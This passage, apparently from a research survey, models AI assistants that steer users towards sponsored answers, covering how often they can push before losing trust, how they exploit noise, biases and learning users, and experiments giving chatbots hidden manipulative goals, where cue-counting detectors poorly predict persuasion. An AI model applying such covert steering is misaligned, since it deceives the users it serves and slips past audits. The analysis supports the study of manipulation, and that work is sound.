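A slightly unreliable user does better than a perfectly reliable one if the assistant knows about the unreliability and leaves a margin for it. The assistant does worst when λ is just above 1, where its best payoff is about 2.51. At lower values of λ, users respond so weakly that the assistant stops trying to earn their trust and pushes every time. A user who chooses at random relies on the assistant half the time whatever it does, so pushing every time gives the assistant a payoff of 3.

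In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in simulated computer networks, where a defender places decoys and an attacker picks a target. In one network, the defender's lowest achievable loss was 47.3 against a nearly random attacker, 51.2 against a moderately confused one and 48.9 against a perfect one.

They also show why ties are so common. At the leader's optimum, the follower often likes several other actions as much as the one the leader wants. In one of their games, the textbook solution left the attacker indifferent between nine targets. It gave the defender a predicted loss of 63.1, assuming the attacker would pick the target the defender preferred. Against attackers who split their choices among the nine, the loss was about 80. In a similar game with different vulnerability scores, the tied targets were nearly equivalent for the defender,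 and the actual and predicted losses differed by only half a point. How much the leader loses by ignoring noise therefore depends mainly on how much its payoff varies across the tied actions. In the recommendation game this variation is large, since the leader's payoff is 2 higher when the user relies.

The kind of noise also matters. Suppose a user best-responds nine times out of ten and tosses a coin the tenth time. Pushing 49 per cent of the time still earns 3.39 from this user, because small advantages sway them as reliably as large ones. Rahman and colleagues tested one defence, designed for a logit attacker, against 18 simulated attackers who made different kinds of mistakes. It did better than the textbook defence against 12 of them and slightly worse against four, all of whom concentrated on a single best target.

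### Persuading a noisy buyer

In the purchase example, the textbook scheme recommends every suitable product and 3/7 of the unsuitable ones. The table shows the results for a buyer with λ = 5.

| Share of unsuitable products recommended | How often the assistant recommends | Chance that the user follows a recommendation | Total sales | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 99% | 30.3% | 0.29 |
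| 0.21 | 45% | 85% | 38.2% | 0.13 |
| 3/7 | 60% | 50% | 30.3% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 100% | 12% | 11.9% | −0.05 |

Under the textbook scheme, the assistant sells exactly as much as it would by advising honestly, because it makes twice as many recommendations but users follow only half of them. The assistant does best by recommending about 21 per cent of unsuitable products, so that roughly two in three recommendations are right.

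Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, prove in general that when the sender wants one particular action and the receiver chooses between two by logit response, the sender should reveal more information the less reliable the receiver is. A sender who doesn't know λ can choose a single scheme that guarantees at least 89.96 per cent of the utility it could get if it knew λ. The scheme designed for a perfect receiver guarantees only 50 per cent.

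The textbook scheme does worst relative to the best scheme when users are almost perfectly rational. It sells about 30 per cent at any large but finite λ, because the users it leaves exactly indifferent split evenly. The best scheme sells 55 per cent at λ = 50 and approaches 60 per cent as λ grows, so the ratio of the textbook scheme's sales to the best scheme's falls towards one half.

When there are more than two kinds of product, noise in the buyer's choices also changes what the assistant should reveal about the products it doesn't recommend. Suppose half of these would give the user −0.1 and the other half −1.9. A perfect buyer wouldn't buy either kind, so it makes no difference whether the assistant says which is which. If it calls them all "not recommended", they are worth −1 on average, and a buyer with λ = 5 buys 0.7 per cent of them. If it identifies the −0.1 products, the same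 buyer buys 38 per cent of those and almost none of the others, which is 19 per cent overall.

The extra information raises this buyer's average loss from 0.007 to 0.019. This can't happen to a perfectly rational user, who could always ignore the information. Feng and colleagues also give an example in which a noisy receiver is better off with less information. But they show that switching from the textbook scheme to the best one for a known λ never lowers the user's expected payoff.

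These guarantees hold only if the sender earns the same from every sale. An earlier version of the work, *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022), shows that if the sender earns more in some states than in others, no scheme can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff for every λ. An assistant whose commission varies between products would therefore need at least a rough estimate of how reliable its users are.

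### Experiments with human followers

The best evidence on how people respond to a known commitment comes from security games. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) asked people recruited online to attack one of eight gates protected by three guards. The screen showed the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for getting through and the penalty for getting caught. At least 80 people played each version of the game. Players earned a cent per point and learned their results only at the end.

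About two thirds of the players did not choose the gate a perfectly rational attacker would have chosen. Roughly 10 per cent picked a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 when the defence left it almost unguarded. Logit response, with a best-fitting λ of 0.55, predicted how the choices spread across the gates much better than perfect rationality did. Defences designed for logit attackers beat the textbook defence in six of the seven sets of payoffs, with no significant difference in the seventh.

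Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, then compared the logit model's predictions with people's choices under 100 sets of payoffs. The choices were statistically consistent with the predictions in only 8 per cent of the sets. The figure rose to 51 per cent with a modified version, which keeps the noise but replaces expected payoff with a weighted sum of the probability of a guard, the reward and the penalty. According to the fitted weights, ten percentage points more risk of meeting a guard put people off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, whatever the stakes. In an expected-value calculation, the same extra risk would matter more at gates with larger stakes.

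People's errors in this game were therefore partly systematic, and a leader who knew the pattern could use it. Nguyen and colleagues compared defences based on the modified model with MATCH, an algorithm that limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, without modelling the attacker. MATCH had beaten the plain logit approach in an earlier study, but the modified model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one.

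Expertise made people's choices only slightly less noisy. The best-fitting λ was 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Against these experts, the modified model's defence did better than the textbook one in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19.

Payoffs in these games ranged from −10 to 10, so a λ of 0.77 becomes about 15 when payoffs are rescaled to a range of 1, as in the recommendation game. If users of an assistant were that reliable, its best commitment would be to push about 37 per cent of the time, for a payoff of 3.33. This is only a rough guide, because λ may vary from task to task. Real users are probably noisier than the players, who saw the leader's exact probabilities, which users of an assistant almost never do. But the players got no feedback during the games, whereas participants in the cursor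 experiments by Chasnov and colleagues did, and they settled close to the best response.

The security games also put people in direct conflict with the leader, and none of the experiments involved an assistant giving advice. The experiments are better evidence for the general claim that people respond noisily to commitments than for any particular number.

### Misjudged odds

In prospect theory, a standard account of how people judge risks, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. One common formula replaces a probability x with x^γ/(x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ). With γ = 0.64, one of the values that Yang and colleagues used, a 10 per cent chance counts as about 18 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 74 per cent.

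Distorted odds make no difference in the basic recommendation game, where both options have the same prize and the threshold stays at even odds. But in the variant where relying on even advice is worth 2, a rational user stops relying once two-thirds of answers are pushed. A user with distorted odds keeps relying until the share reaches about 72 per cent, even though the theory assumes that a prize of 2 feels less than twice as good as a prize of 1. At that point, relying gives the user 0.56 on average, while checking would give 0.72. The assistant gets 3.72, slightly more than the 3.67 it could get from a rational user.

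People who have seen little of the leader's behaviour may also lean towards assuming that every possibility is equally likely, a tendency called anchoring. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes a 2009 experiment by Pita and colleagues in which a defence that allowed for anchoring did best against people with limited observations. In the same variant of the recommendation game, a user who shifts their estimate a quarter of the way towards even odds also tolerates about 72 per cent of answers being pushed.

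The evidence for using these biases is mixed. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, defences based on prospect theory generally did worse than those based on logit response. One likely reason is that the simplest of them assumed people would always choose the gate that looked best under distorted odds, which left no margin for noise.

### Stronger incentives and weaker responses

In the quadratic game, the user chooses h and the machine follows a rule m = Lh. Setting the derivative of the user's cost to zero gives their best response to each slope:

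h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75)

| Slope L | User's h | Resulting m | User's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 1.76 | 0.301 | 0.530 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.700 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.683 | 0.0004 |

As the rule gets steeper, h rises to about 0.30 near L = 1.76 and then falls. The user wants m to be between about 0.6 and 0.7, so raising h is worthwhile under a moderately steep rule, where it brings m closer to that range. Under a very steep rule, a small h is enough, and a larger one would push m too high. Likewise, if an assistant rewards use generously enough, users can get all the help they want while using it less.

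A provider that relied on small tests would miss this. Raising L from 1 to 1.1 raises h from 0.200 to 0.228. At that rate, h would be 0.75 at L = 3, but it is 0.233. A provider aiming for h = 0.4 would expect to reach it at about L = 1.7, but no slope raises h above 0.301. The provider would have to try a different kind of rule, such as a line that doesn't pass through h = 0 and m = 0.

The machine in the third cursor experiment avoided most of this problem by retesting after every small step, but that works only where the results differ enough to measure. For very steep rules, the machine's cost hardly changes with the slope (0.191 at L = 10 and 0.196 at L = 20), so two nearby slopes would look almost the same.

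### Users who want one extreme or the other

Zheng and Başar show that a straight-line rule is enough if the follower's cost is convex. Suppose instead that the user's own cost is (h² − 1)², which is 0 at h = 1 and h = −1 and rises to 1 at h = 0. For example, a student might like to hand a whole assignment to a tutoring assistant (h = 1) or do it all alone (h = −1), but dislike sharing the work (h = 0). The provider wants the student to share the work, and can add a penalty m that depends on h, such as a delay or a fee.

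No straight-line charge will keep the student at 0. The charge at 0 is then exactly halfway between the charges at −1 and 1, so the charge at one or both of those points is no higher than at 0. By moving there, the student avoids the cost of 1 without facing a higher charge. The charge m = 2h² does work, because it changes the student's total cost to h⁴ + 1, which is lowest at h = 0. The student then has a cost of 1 instead of the 0 they would have without the charge.

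Linear charges can also cause sudden jumps. A charge of 0.01h makes −1 very slightly better than 1, and a charge of −0.01h does the opposite. A perfectly rational student would therefore switch from −1 to 1 in response to this tiny change.

A student who only tries small adjustments would instead drift down from h = 1 to 0.84 as the charge rose to 1h, and to 0.65 at 1.5h. Just above 1.54h, they would suddenly drop to about −1.15. Tests with small charges would not reveal this jump. If the provider then removed the charge, the student would move to −1 and stay there rather than return to 1.

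Noise makes it harder to keep the student near the middle. Under the charge 2h², the student loses very little by missing 0 slightly. A student with λ = 5 would typically be about 0.39 away from the target. Doubling the charge to 4h² would reduce that distance to about 0.21.

### Reactance and saturation

People sometimes resist advice because they feel it is pressuring them, a response psychologists call reactance. A simple way to add this to the recommendation game is to suppose that relying on an assistant that pushes with probability p annoys the user by kp. Relying is then worth 1 − p − kp and checking is still worth p, so the user stops relying once p exceeds 1/(2 + k). If k is 1, the assistant can push only one answer in three, which gives it a payoff of 3.33.

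Reactance limits steering here much as noise does. The user also gets better advice because of the resentment, since two in three answers are now even, up from one in two. A very resentful user would still rely on an assistant that never pushed, so reactance can remove the assistant's gain from 3 to 3.5 but not its gain from 2 to 3. An assistant that didn't know about the resentment and pushed 49 per cent of the time would get only 1.49.

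An assistant can also exploit reactance. If a user predictably does the opposite of what the assistant suggests, it can sell one product by recommending another. This works only if the user doesn't realise that the assistant expects this reaction.

Saturation means that additional pressure has less and less effect. Logit response implies it, because the probability of an action can't rise above 1. Suppose a user with λ = 5 would lose 1 by switching to the sponsored product. Without a discount, the user switches 0.7 per cent of the time. If the assistant offers a discount worth 0.5, this rises to 8 per cent, and discounts of 1, 1.5 and 2 raise it to 50, 92 and 99 per cent. A provider that extrapolated from the smallest discount would underestimate the effect of the next one, and one that extrapolated from discounts around 1 would overestimate the effect of the largest.

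These examples illustrate how reactance and saturation would affect steering. Experiments that vary how openly and how often an assistant pushes are needed to measure how strong either effect is among users of AI assistants.

### What noise tells the provider

With perfect responders, the provider can't find the threshold for pushing without crossing it. If users are noisy, it can estimate the threshold from how reliance falls at lower rates of pushing. When λ = 5, 98.2 per cent of users rely on the assistant if it pushes a tenth of the time and 95.3 per cent if it pushes a fifth of the time, so the log odds of relying fall from 4 to 3. If the log odds keep falling in a straight line, as logit response implies, they reach 0 at the threshold, p = 1/2.

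The provider could therefore estimate the threshold from two cautious tests. With 10,000 users at each rate, the standard error would be about three percentage points. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), on inferring followers' payoffs, refers in its subtitle to "the blessing of bounded rationality". But the method is only as reliable as the logit assumption, and the results from the security games give reason to doubt that assumption.

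Noise has the opposite effect when the provider wants to tailor its policy to each user, because random choices make users harder to tell apart. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that pays people to make greener choices and learns from their past behaviour how large a payment each person needs. A person could pretend to need a larger payment, but only by repeatedly choosing as if they did, which means giving up options they prefer. The harder it is for the regulator to tell types of people apart, the less a person can gain by pretending. Noise therefore weakens personalised steering, but it also makes pretending a less useful defence against it.

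All of these models describe the user by a payoff formula and perhaps a noise level, but people talking to an assistant respond to wording and reasons. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) instead models both players as language models that reason in language, each choosing a prompt to guide its reasoning. The leader doesn't know how the follower thinks, so it chooses from a set of simplified descriptions, such as a follower who is sensitive to deadlines or one who avoids risk. It then writes the message that would work best on the follower it has chosen. In equilibrium, its description is the one in the set that best matches the follower's actual responses.

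Zhu illustrates this with a fraudulent email that succeeds about 25 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from assumed probabilities, not from tests on people or language models. The framework allows for a follower who is swayed by an official tone or becomes suspicious of an urgent one, which a single λ can't easily capture, but it doesn't predict how often either happens.

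## Users who learn and users who lead

Most users in the models so far know the assistant's policy, or a distorted version of it, before they act. Real users rarely see a policy, so they have to judge an assistant by its past answers. Some may also realise that the assistant is learning about them and act differently to influence what it learns.

### Learning from past answers

Suppose a user in the recommendation game finds out after each conversation whether the assistant pushed, and relies on the next answer unless more than half of the past ones were pushes. An assistant that knows this can advise evenly in the first 50 of 100 conversations and push in the other 50. The user relies every time, because the share of pushes does not reach half until the last conversation is over. The assistant gets 3 per conversation in the first half and 4 in the second, while the user gets 1 and then 0.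 The assistant therefore averages 3.5, the same as from its best mixed commitment, without randomising or announcing anything.

By a common standard, the user has still learned well. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned, minus what the player actually earned:

regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here u is the user's payoff, and aₜ and bₜ are the actions of the assistant and the user in round t. A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the other player does, so that its average regret shrinks to zero. In the example, the user earned 50. Always relying or always checking would also have earned 50, so the user's regret is 0. Relying in the first half and checking in the second would have earned 100, but regret compares the user only with someone who never switches.

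The user's simple rule isn't a no-regret method against every opponent. An assistant that pushed whenever the user was about to rely on it, and advised evenly whenever they were about to check, would leave them with a payoff of 0 every time. The assistant would average only 2.5, so it has no reason to do this. Standard no-regret methods prevent this outcome by randomising when the past totals are close. One of them, multiplicative weights, is logit response applied to each action's total past payoff. Against a user who learns this way over 1,000 conversations, with a standard learning rate, the two-phase plan still averages about 3.46.

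### What a leader can extract from a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, given enough rounds and a mild condition on the game. The leader only has to play its best mixture with a small safety margin. If the assistant pushes 40 per cent of the time, each check lowers the user's expected payoff by 0.2. A user whose total regret over 10,000 conversations is at most 100 can therefore check at most about 500 times, and the assistant's payoff averages at least 3.3. At 49 per cent, each check would lower the user's expected payoff by only 0.02, so the same regret would allow 5,000 checks.

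In the recommendation game, the assistant can't average more than 3.5 in the long run against a no-regret learner. Always checking would have changed the user's action only in the conversations where they relied on the assistant. If clearly more than half of the answers in those conversations were pushes, always checking would have earned the user more, so they would have regret. The assistant therefore averages at most about 3.5 over the conversations where the user relies, and gets at most 2 in each one where they check. Deng and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg payoff is also the most that can be averaged against a no-regret learner in every other game where the learner has only two actions, and in constant-sum games.

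With three actions, the leader can sometimes do better. Suppose the user can also buy whatever the assistant recommends under a money-back guarantee, which gives the user 2/3 whether or not the assistant pushed. The assistant gets 5 from such a purchase if it pushed and 0 if it advised evenly. These payoffs are invented for illustration. The assistant's best commitment now earns 3.33. But suppose the user always picks the action with the highest past total, with ties going the assistant's way, and the assistant follows this plan:

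| Conversations | Assistant | User | Assistant's payoff each | User's payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | advises evenly | relies | 3 | 1 |
| 21–30 | pushes | relies | 4 | 0 |
| 31–60 | pushes | buys with guarantee | 5 | 2/3 |

The assistant averages 4.17. The user earns 40 in total, the same as they would have by always checking or always using the guarantee, so they have no regret. Checking would have been their best response in the last 30 conversations, but it would have earned nothing in the first 20, so its running total catches up only at the end.

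A mean-based learner rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Many popular no-regret methods are mean-based. Deng and colleagues prove that in some games a leader can use a single plan to earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against every mean-based learner. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) attribute this advantage to the memory built into these methods.

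A more careful learner asks, for each action, whether replacing it with another every time they took it would have earned more. The user above would notice that 30 purchases under the guarantee earned 20, while checking on those occasions would have earned 30. Learners who also avoid this kind of regret are called no-swap-regret learners. Deng and colleagues show that no leader can earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against them in the long run.

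However, a leader may find it easier to learn about no-swap-regret learners. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds a leader needs to find its Stackelberg strategy grows polynomially with the number of actions against these learners, but exponentially against mean-based ones.

The leader's guarantee can also fail when several learners affect one another's payoffs, as a buyer and a seller do. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg payoff. That payoff assumes the followers reach a Nash equilibrium with each other after seeing the leader's commitment, but no-regret learners may not reach one.

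### When the assistant does not know what the user wants

All of these plans require the leader to know the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) that without this knowledge, no method gets a leader its Stackelberg payoff against every no-regret learner.

The same argument applies to the recommendation game. Suppose some users enjoy checking so much that they always check, while others have the usual payoffs. The assistant's best commitment against the first group is to push every time, which gives it a payoff of 2. Each even answer to someone who checks lowers its payoff by 1, so it can't experiment with even advice for long. An ordinary user can therefore check throughout without regret, because checking is the right response to an assistant that nearly always pushes. The assistant gets 2 from this user instead of 3.5, and the user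 gets 1 instead of 0.5. If the assistant experimented for longer, the ordinary user could switch to a standard no-regret method, but by then the assistant would have lost too much on the users who always check.

The proof uses a learner tailored to the leader's method, so the result describes a worst case. Few users would hide their preferences as well as this learner does.

The leader can steer a no-regret learner without knowing the exact payoffs if it has a good estimate of where the learner's best response changes. In the recommendation game, this is a single number, the threshold for pushing. The leader must find this number in a small share of the rounds and then stay slightly on the safe side of it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that its total shortfall then grows at most like the square root of the product of T, the number of rounds, and the learner's regret, which is essentially the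 best possible rate. If regret grows like the square root of T, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many conversations.

An assistant that knows how the user learns can estimate the threshold, which is how often it can push before checking becomes the user's better choice. Suppose the user becomes more likely to rely after each round in which relying was the better choice, and less likely after each round in which checking was. If the threshold is 2/3, reliance rises when the assistant pushes half the time, falls when it pushes three-quarters of the time, and rises again at five-eighths. Each trial halves the remaining range, so seven trials locate the threshold to within one percentage point. However, the model lets the assistant see the user's exact probabilities. A provider sees only whether each user relied, so it would have to combine data from many users who learn in the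 same way.

### Users who distort their behaviour

An ordinary user who always checks benefits from hiding what they want. How much a user can gain this way depends on how far they have to depart from their own preferences.

In the shared-task game of Güçlü and colleagues, only the follower knows the task's size. Suppose the size is 1 and the leader estimates it from the follower's average contribution. If the follower is honest, each side contributes 0.25. If it instead exaggerates by the same amount every round, its best contribution according to the cost formulas is 0.4. The leader then estimates the size as 1.6 and also contributes 0.4. The follower does more work, but its cost falls from 0.31 to 0.20 because more of the task gets done. The leader's cost rises from 0.50 to 0.68.

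The follower would prefer an even higher estimate, but stops at 1.6 because it would lose more than it gained by exaggerating further. The leader's worst-case loss grows with the total amount the follower can distort its behaviour. A better learning method can't prevent this, because if the leader could tell two task sizes apart precisely, a follower with the smaller task would benefit from imitating one with the larger.

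Manipulation can also help the leader slightly. In another version of the game, the leader uses a crude estimate that averages 46 per cent of the true size. A little exaggeration raises the average to 48 per cent and reduces the leader's loss from not knowing the size by about 0.3 per cent. With a larger manipulation budget, the loss is about 6 per cent higher than with no manipulation.

In the model by Araldo and colleagues, a regulator pays for greener choices. People have less freedom in this model because they must consistently act like the type they pretend to be.

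A discount on a sponsored product shows why this matters. Suppose a user values the product 1 more than the alternative and chooses by logit response with λ = 1. They buy it 73 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.73 per round. The assistant gives a discount of 1 to reluctant users, who value the product 1 less than the alternative. If the user could get the discount just by claiming to be reluctant, they would average 1.76. If they have to behave like a reluctant user, they average only 0.27 until the assistant believes them, which is 0.46 less than they would get without pretending. After that they average 1.00, a gain of only 0.27, because a reluctant user would turn down even the discounted product half the time. With a discount below about 0.71, pretending would leave them worse off even after the assistant believed them.

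Araldo and colleagues therefore argue that earlier work exaggerated followers' power by letting them simply report a false type. They prove that the gain from pretending in round t is at most R√((t − 1)K/2), where R is how much the largest incentive changes the pretender's payoff and K measures how easily a single choice distinguishes the two types. Pretending can't be worthwhile while this limit is below the loss from acting out of character. In the discount example, this rules out pretending only in the first two rounds, so the guarantee is weak.

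Their simulation is more favourable to the regulator. It uses London travel data and three types of traveller, who prefer cycling, public transport and driving respectively. The loss from pretending was larger than the gain, but the largest incentive was only £0.90, so there was little to gain by pretending. The printed parameters also don't match the paper's ordering of the types, so the simulation is best treated as an illustration.

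### Rules that put the user in charge

A user can also commit to a rule, such as "I rely until I catch you pushing, and then I always check." If the user notices every push, the assistant gets 3 per conversation by advising evenly, whereas pushing gets it 4 once and at most 2 in each later conversation. The assistant is now the follower, as the fastest machines were in the cursor experiments, and the user gets 1 instead of the 0.5 they would get under the assistant's best mixture.

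Such a rule works only if the user is likely enough to catch a push. A push gains the assistant 1 now, and getting caught lowers its payoff by 1 in every later conversation. The assistant therefore gains nothing by pushing instead of giving even-handed advice if the chance of getting caught times the expected number of later conversations is at least 1. When users catch one push in ten, the rule works only if the assistant expects at least ten more conversations with them.

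Detecting a push may also take effort. If users can catch one only by checking, a user who checks one answer in ten at random gets 0.9 on average from an even-handed assistant, still much better than the 0.5 they would get as a follower. These checks also reduce what the assistant gains from trust, so it must now expect about 12.5 further conversations.

The assistant also needs to care about those later conversations, and the user needs the patience to carry out the threat. After being caught, the assistant may go back to even advice, and the user would then get 1 from relying and 0 from checking. But a user who goes back to relying immediately doesn't deter the assistant from pushing. If the user catches every push, checking for only two conversations afterwards is enough to make pushing a loss for an assistant that values later conversations almost as much as the current one.

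Finally, the user needs an independent source of information. When the assistant pushes, checking gives the user a payoff of 1 because such a source exists. If every other source promoted the same product, checking would be useless, and the assistant could expect the user to start relying on it again.

Even then, one user alone can't change the provider's policy. The rule works if many users follow something like it, in which case it resembles the reputation models. It also works if the assistant remembers individual users and adapts its steering to each, because each user can then influence how the assistant steers them.

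### How far ahead the user must look

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with two selves. A deliberate self decides whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The user leads by committing to how often they will engage with each kind of content, and the algorithm responds with whatever maximizes engagement.

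One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that can validate the user's feelings, which prolongs conversations but may delay progress. Suppose a validating session is worth 0.8 to the user and a challenging session is worth 1, but the validating session lasts twice as long. If the user accepts both, the chatbot has no reason to offer the challenging one. For validation to yield less conversation time than challenging the user, the user must refuse validating sessions more than half the time.

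Each refusal means giving up 0.8 now for better sessions later. When most other users are happy with validation, so that the chatbot offers it by default, the user will refuse only if their planning horizon exceeds

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where r(a) is the value of the tempting option and r(b) that of the better one. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the user gives to the next session relative to the current one. In the example, it must exceed 5 sessions. A user who looks less far ahead accepts everything, and the chatbot gets what it wants even though the user is formally the leader. If the tempting option were worth 0.95, the horizon would have to exceed 20 sessions, but the user would then lose only 0.05 per session by giving in. The burden is therefore heaviest where each session matters least, though small losses can add up over years of use.

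A user's ability to lead depends partly on what other users want. If enough of them share the user's aims, the chatbot may offer the better option anyway, or switch after fewer refusals.

A small costly signal also lowers the burden on the user. Suppose the user can click a button to show that they don't want validation, and clicking reduces their payoff by 0.1. The chatbot can infer the user's type from the click, so the user no longer has to refuse every validating session to reveal it. They can accept just under half of these sessions, and the required horizon falls from 5 sessions to 3.5. Shirali's formula implies that the button helps least where temptation is strongest. If validating sessions lasted ten times as long as challenging ones, the user could accept fewer than one in ten, and even a button that didn't reduce their payoff would only shorten the horizon to 4.6.

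Shirali offers no data on real users. The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. The first assumption is doubtful for someone in therapy, who may not be able to tell whether a comforting session helped. Shirali also points out that a provider could itself reduce the burden by training the algorithm to pursue users' long-term benefit instead of engagement.

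## Experiments with chatbots given a hidden goal

In the cursor experiments, a machine moved people towards its own target by changing the penalty for each position. Several research groups have since tested whether a chatbot can do something similar with words. They write a goal, such as winning support for a policy or selling a subscription, into the system prompt, and then have people who don't know about the goal ask the chatbot for advice. The hidden goal represents the leader's objective.

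The participants don't know the assistant's policy, so they aren't followers in the Stackelberg sense. They are more like users who trust an assistant because they can't see its system prompt. The experiments therefore mostly measure what an assistant can gain from a user's false belief, and the theory's limits on steering informed users don't apply.

### Chatbots compared with one-sided cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest of these tests. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in total and covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

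Participants were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the first, the model's system prompt contained a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the second, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt included an instruction not to deceive people or make things up. In the third, participants turned over cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to a chatbot.

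Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, either chatted for at least five exchanges or read the cards, and then gave their view again. In the finance task they divided a hypothetical $1,000, or the local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task they compared two supplements, for example a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't.

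A belief "flipped" if it started on the opposite side of 50 from the goal and crossed over. It was "strengthened" if the participant was neutral or already leaned towards the goal, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80.

Two further tasks tested whether people would act on their final view. One asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to talk to an adviser. The other let participants give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or try a supplement, or stake an extra $1 on their investment plan, which might double or halve that money. They learned only afterwards that the groups, supplements and investments were fictitious.

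The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper. The last column gives odds ratios for the chatbot told to manipulate, with the cards as the baseline. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
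| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
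| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

The chatbots changed beliefs more than they changed behaviour. In the policy task, the chatbot told to manipulate flipped a share of beliefs 18 percentage points higher than the cards did, but it raised the share of donors by less than three points, which could be chance. The differences in consulting an adviser and paying for a supplement could also be chance. The largest effect on spending was in finance, but the measure there seems to count anyone who staked the bonus on their final plan, even if that plan went against the chatbot's advice.

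Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health. Much of this difference seems to come from the cards. The chatbot told to manipulate strengthened 59 per cent of beliefs about health and 49 per cent of those about finance. Its odds ratio is far higher in finance because the cards strengthened only 17 per cent of beliefs there, compared with 58 per cent in health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group.

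Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures how much a chatbot adds to a written case for the same conclusion, not the whole effect of hearing only one side, which is probably larger. But some of the chatbot's advantage may come from conversation, since people who can ask questions may understand an investment better than people who read six cards. A chatbot with no hidden goal would have separated the effect of the goal from the effect of conversation.

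Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American groups differed in only five of 12. In the health and policy tasks, Indian participants were more likely to act on their final view, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the chatbot and card conditions, so they show how readily people in each country changed their minds or committed themselves, but not whether the chatbot had a larger effect in one country than in another. The policies and funds also varied between countries, which makes the differences harder to interpret.

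### Why manipulative cues did not predict success

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. The model detected at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the chatbot given only a covert goal. Yet the two chatbots changed about the same share of beliefs, and people donated and signed petitions at about the same rate with either one.

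The simplest explanation is that both chatbots argued for the same side and the arguments accounted for most of the effect. Some cues may also put people off. Beliefs were less likely to change in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change in those that disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. These are only correlations, and the causation could be reversed. For example, the model could have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. None of the cues was significantly associated with behaviour.

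The cue counts are also unreliable. The model that counted them was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set of difficult ones. Such errors can hide a real relationship.

Other detection methods gave similar results. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, some had a benevolent one and some had none. Shen and colleagues scored every conversation with published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak (0.14).

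An auditor who counts manipulative phrases would therefore learn little about how much an assistant changes its users' minds. This fits the theory, in which an assistant can steer a user by choosing what to recommend, without flattery or threats.

### A neutral chatbot as the comparison

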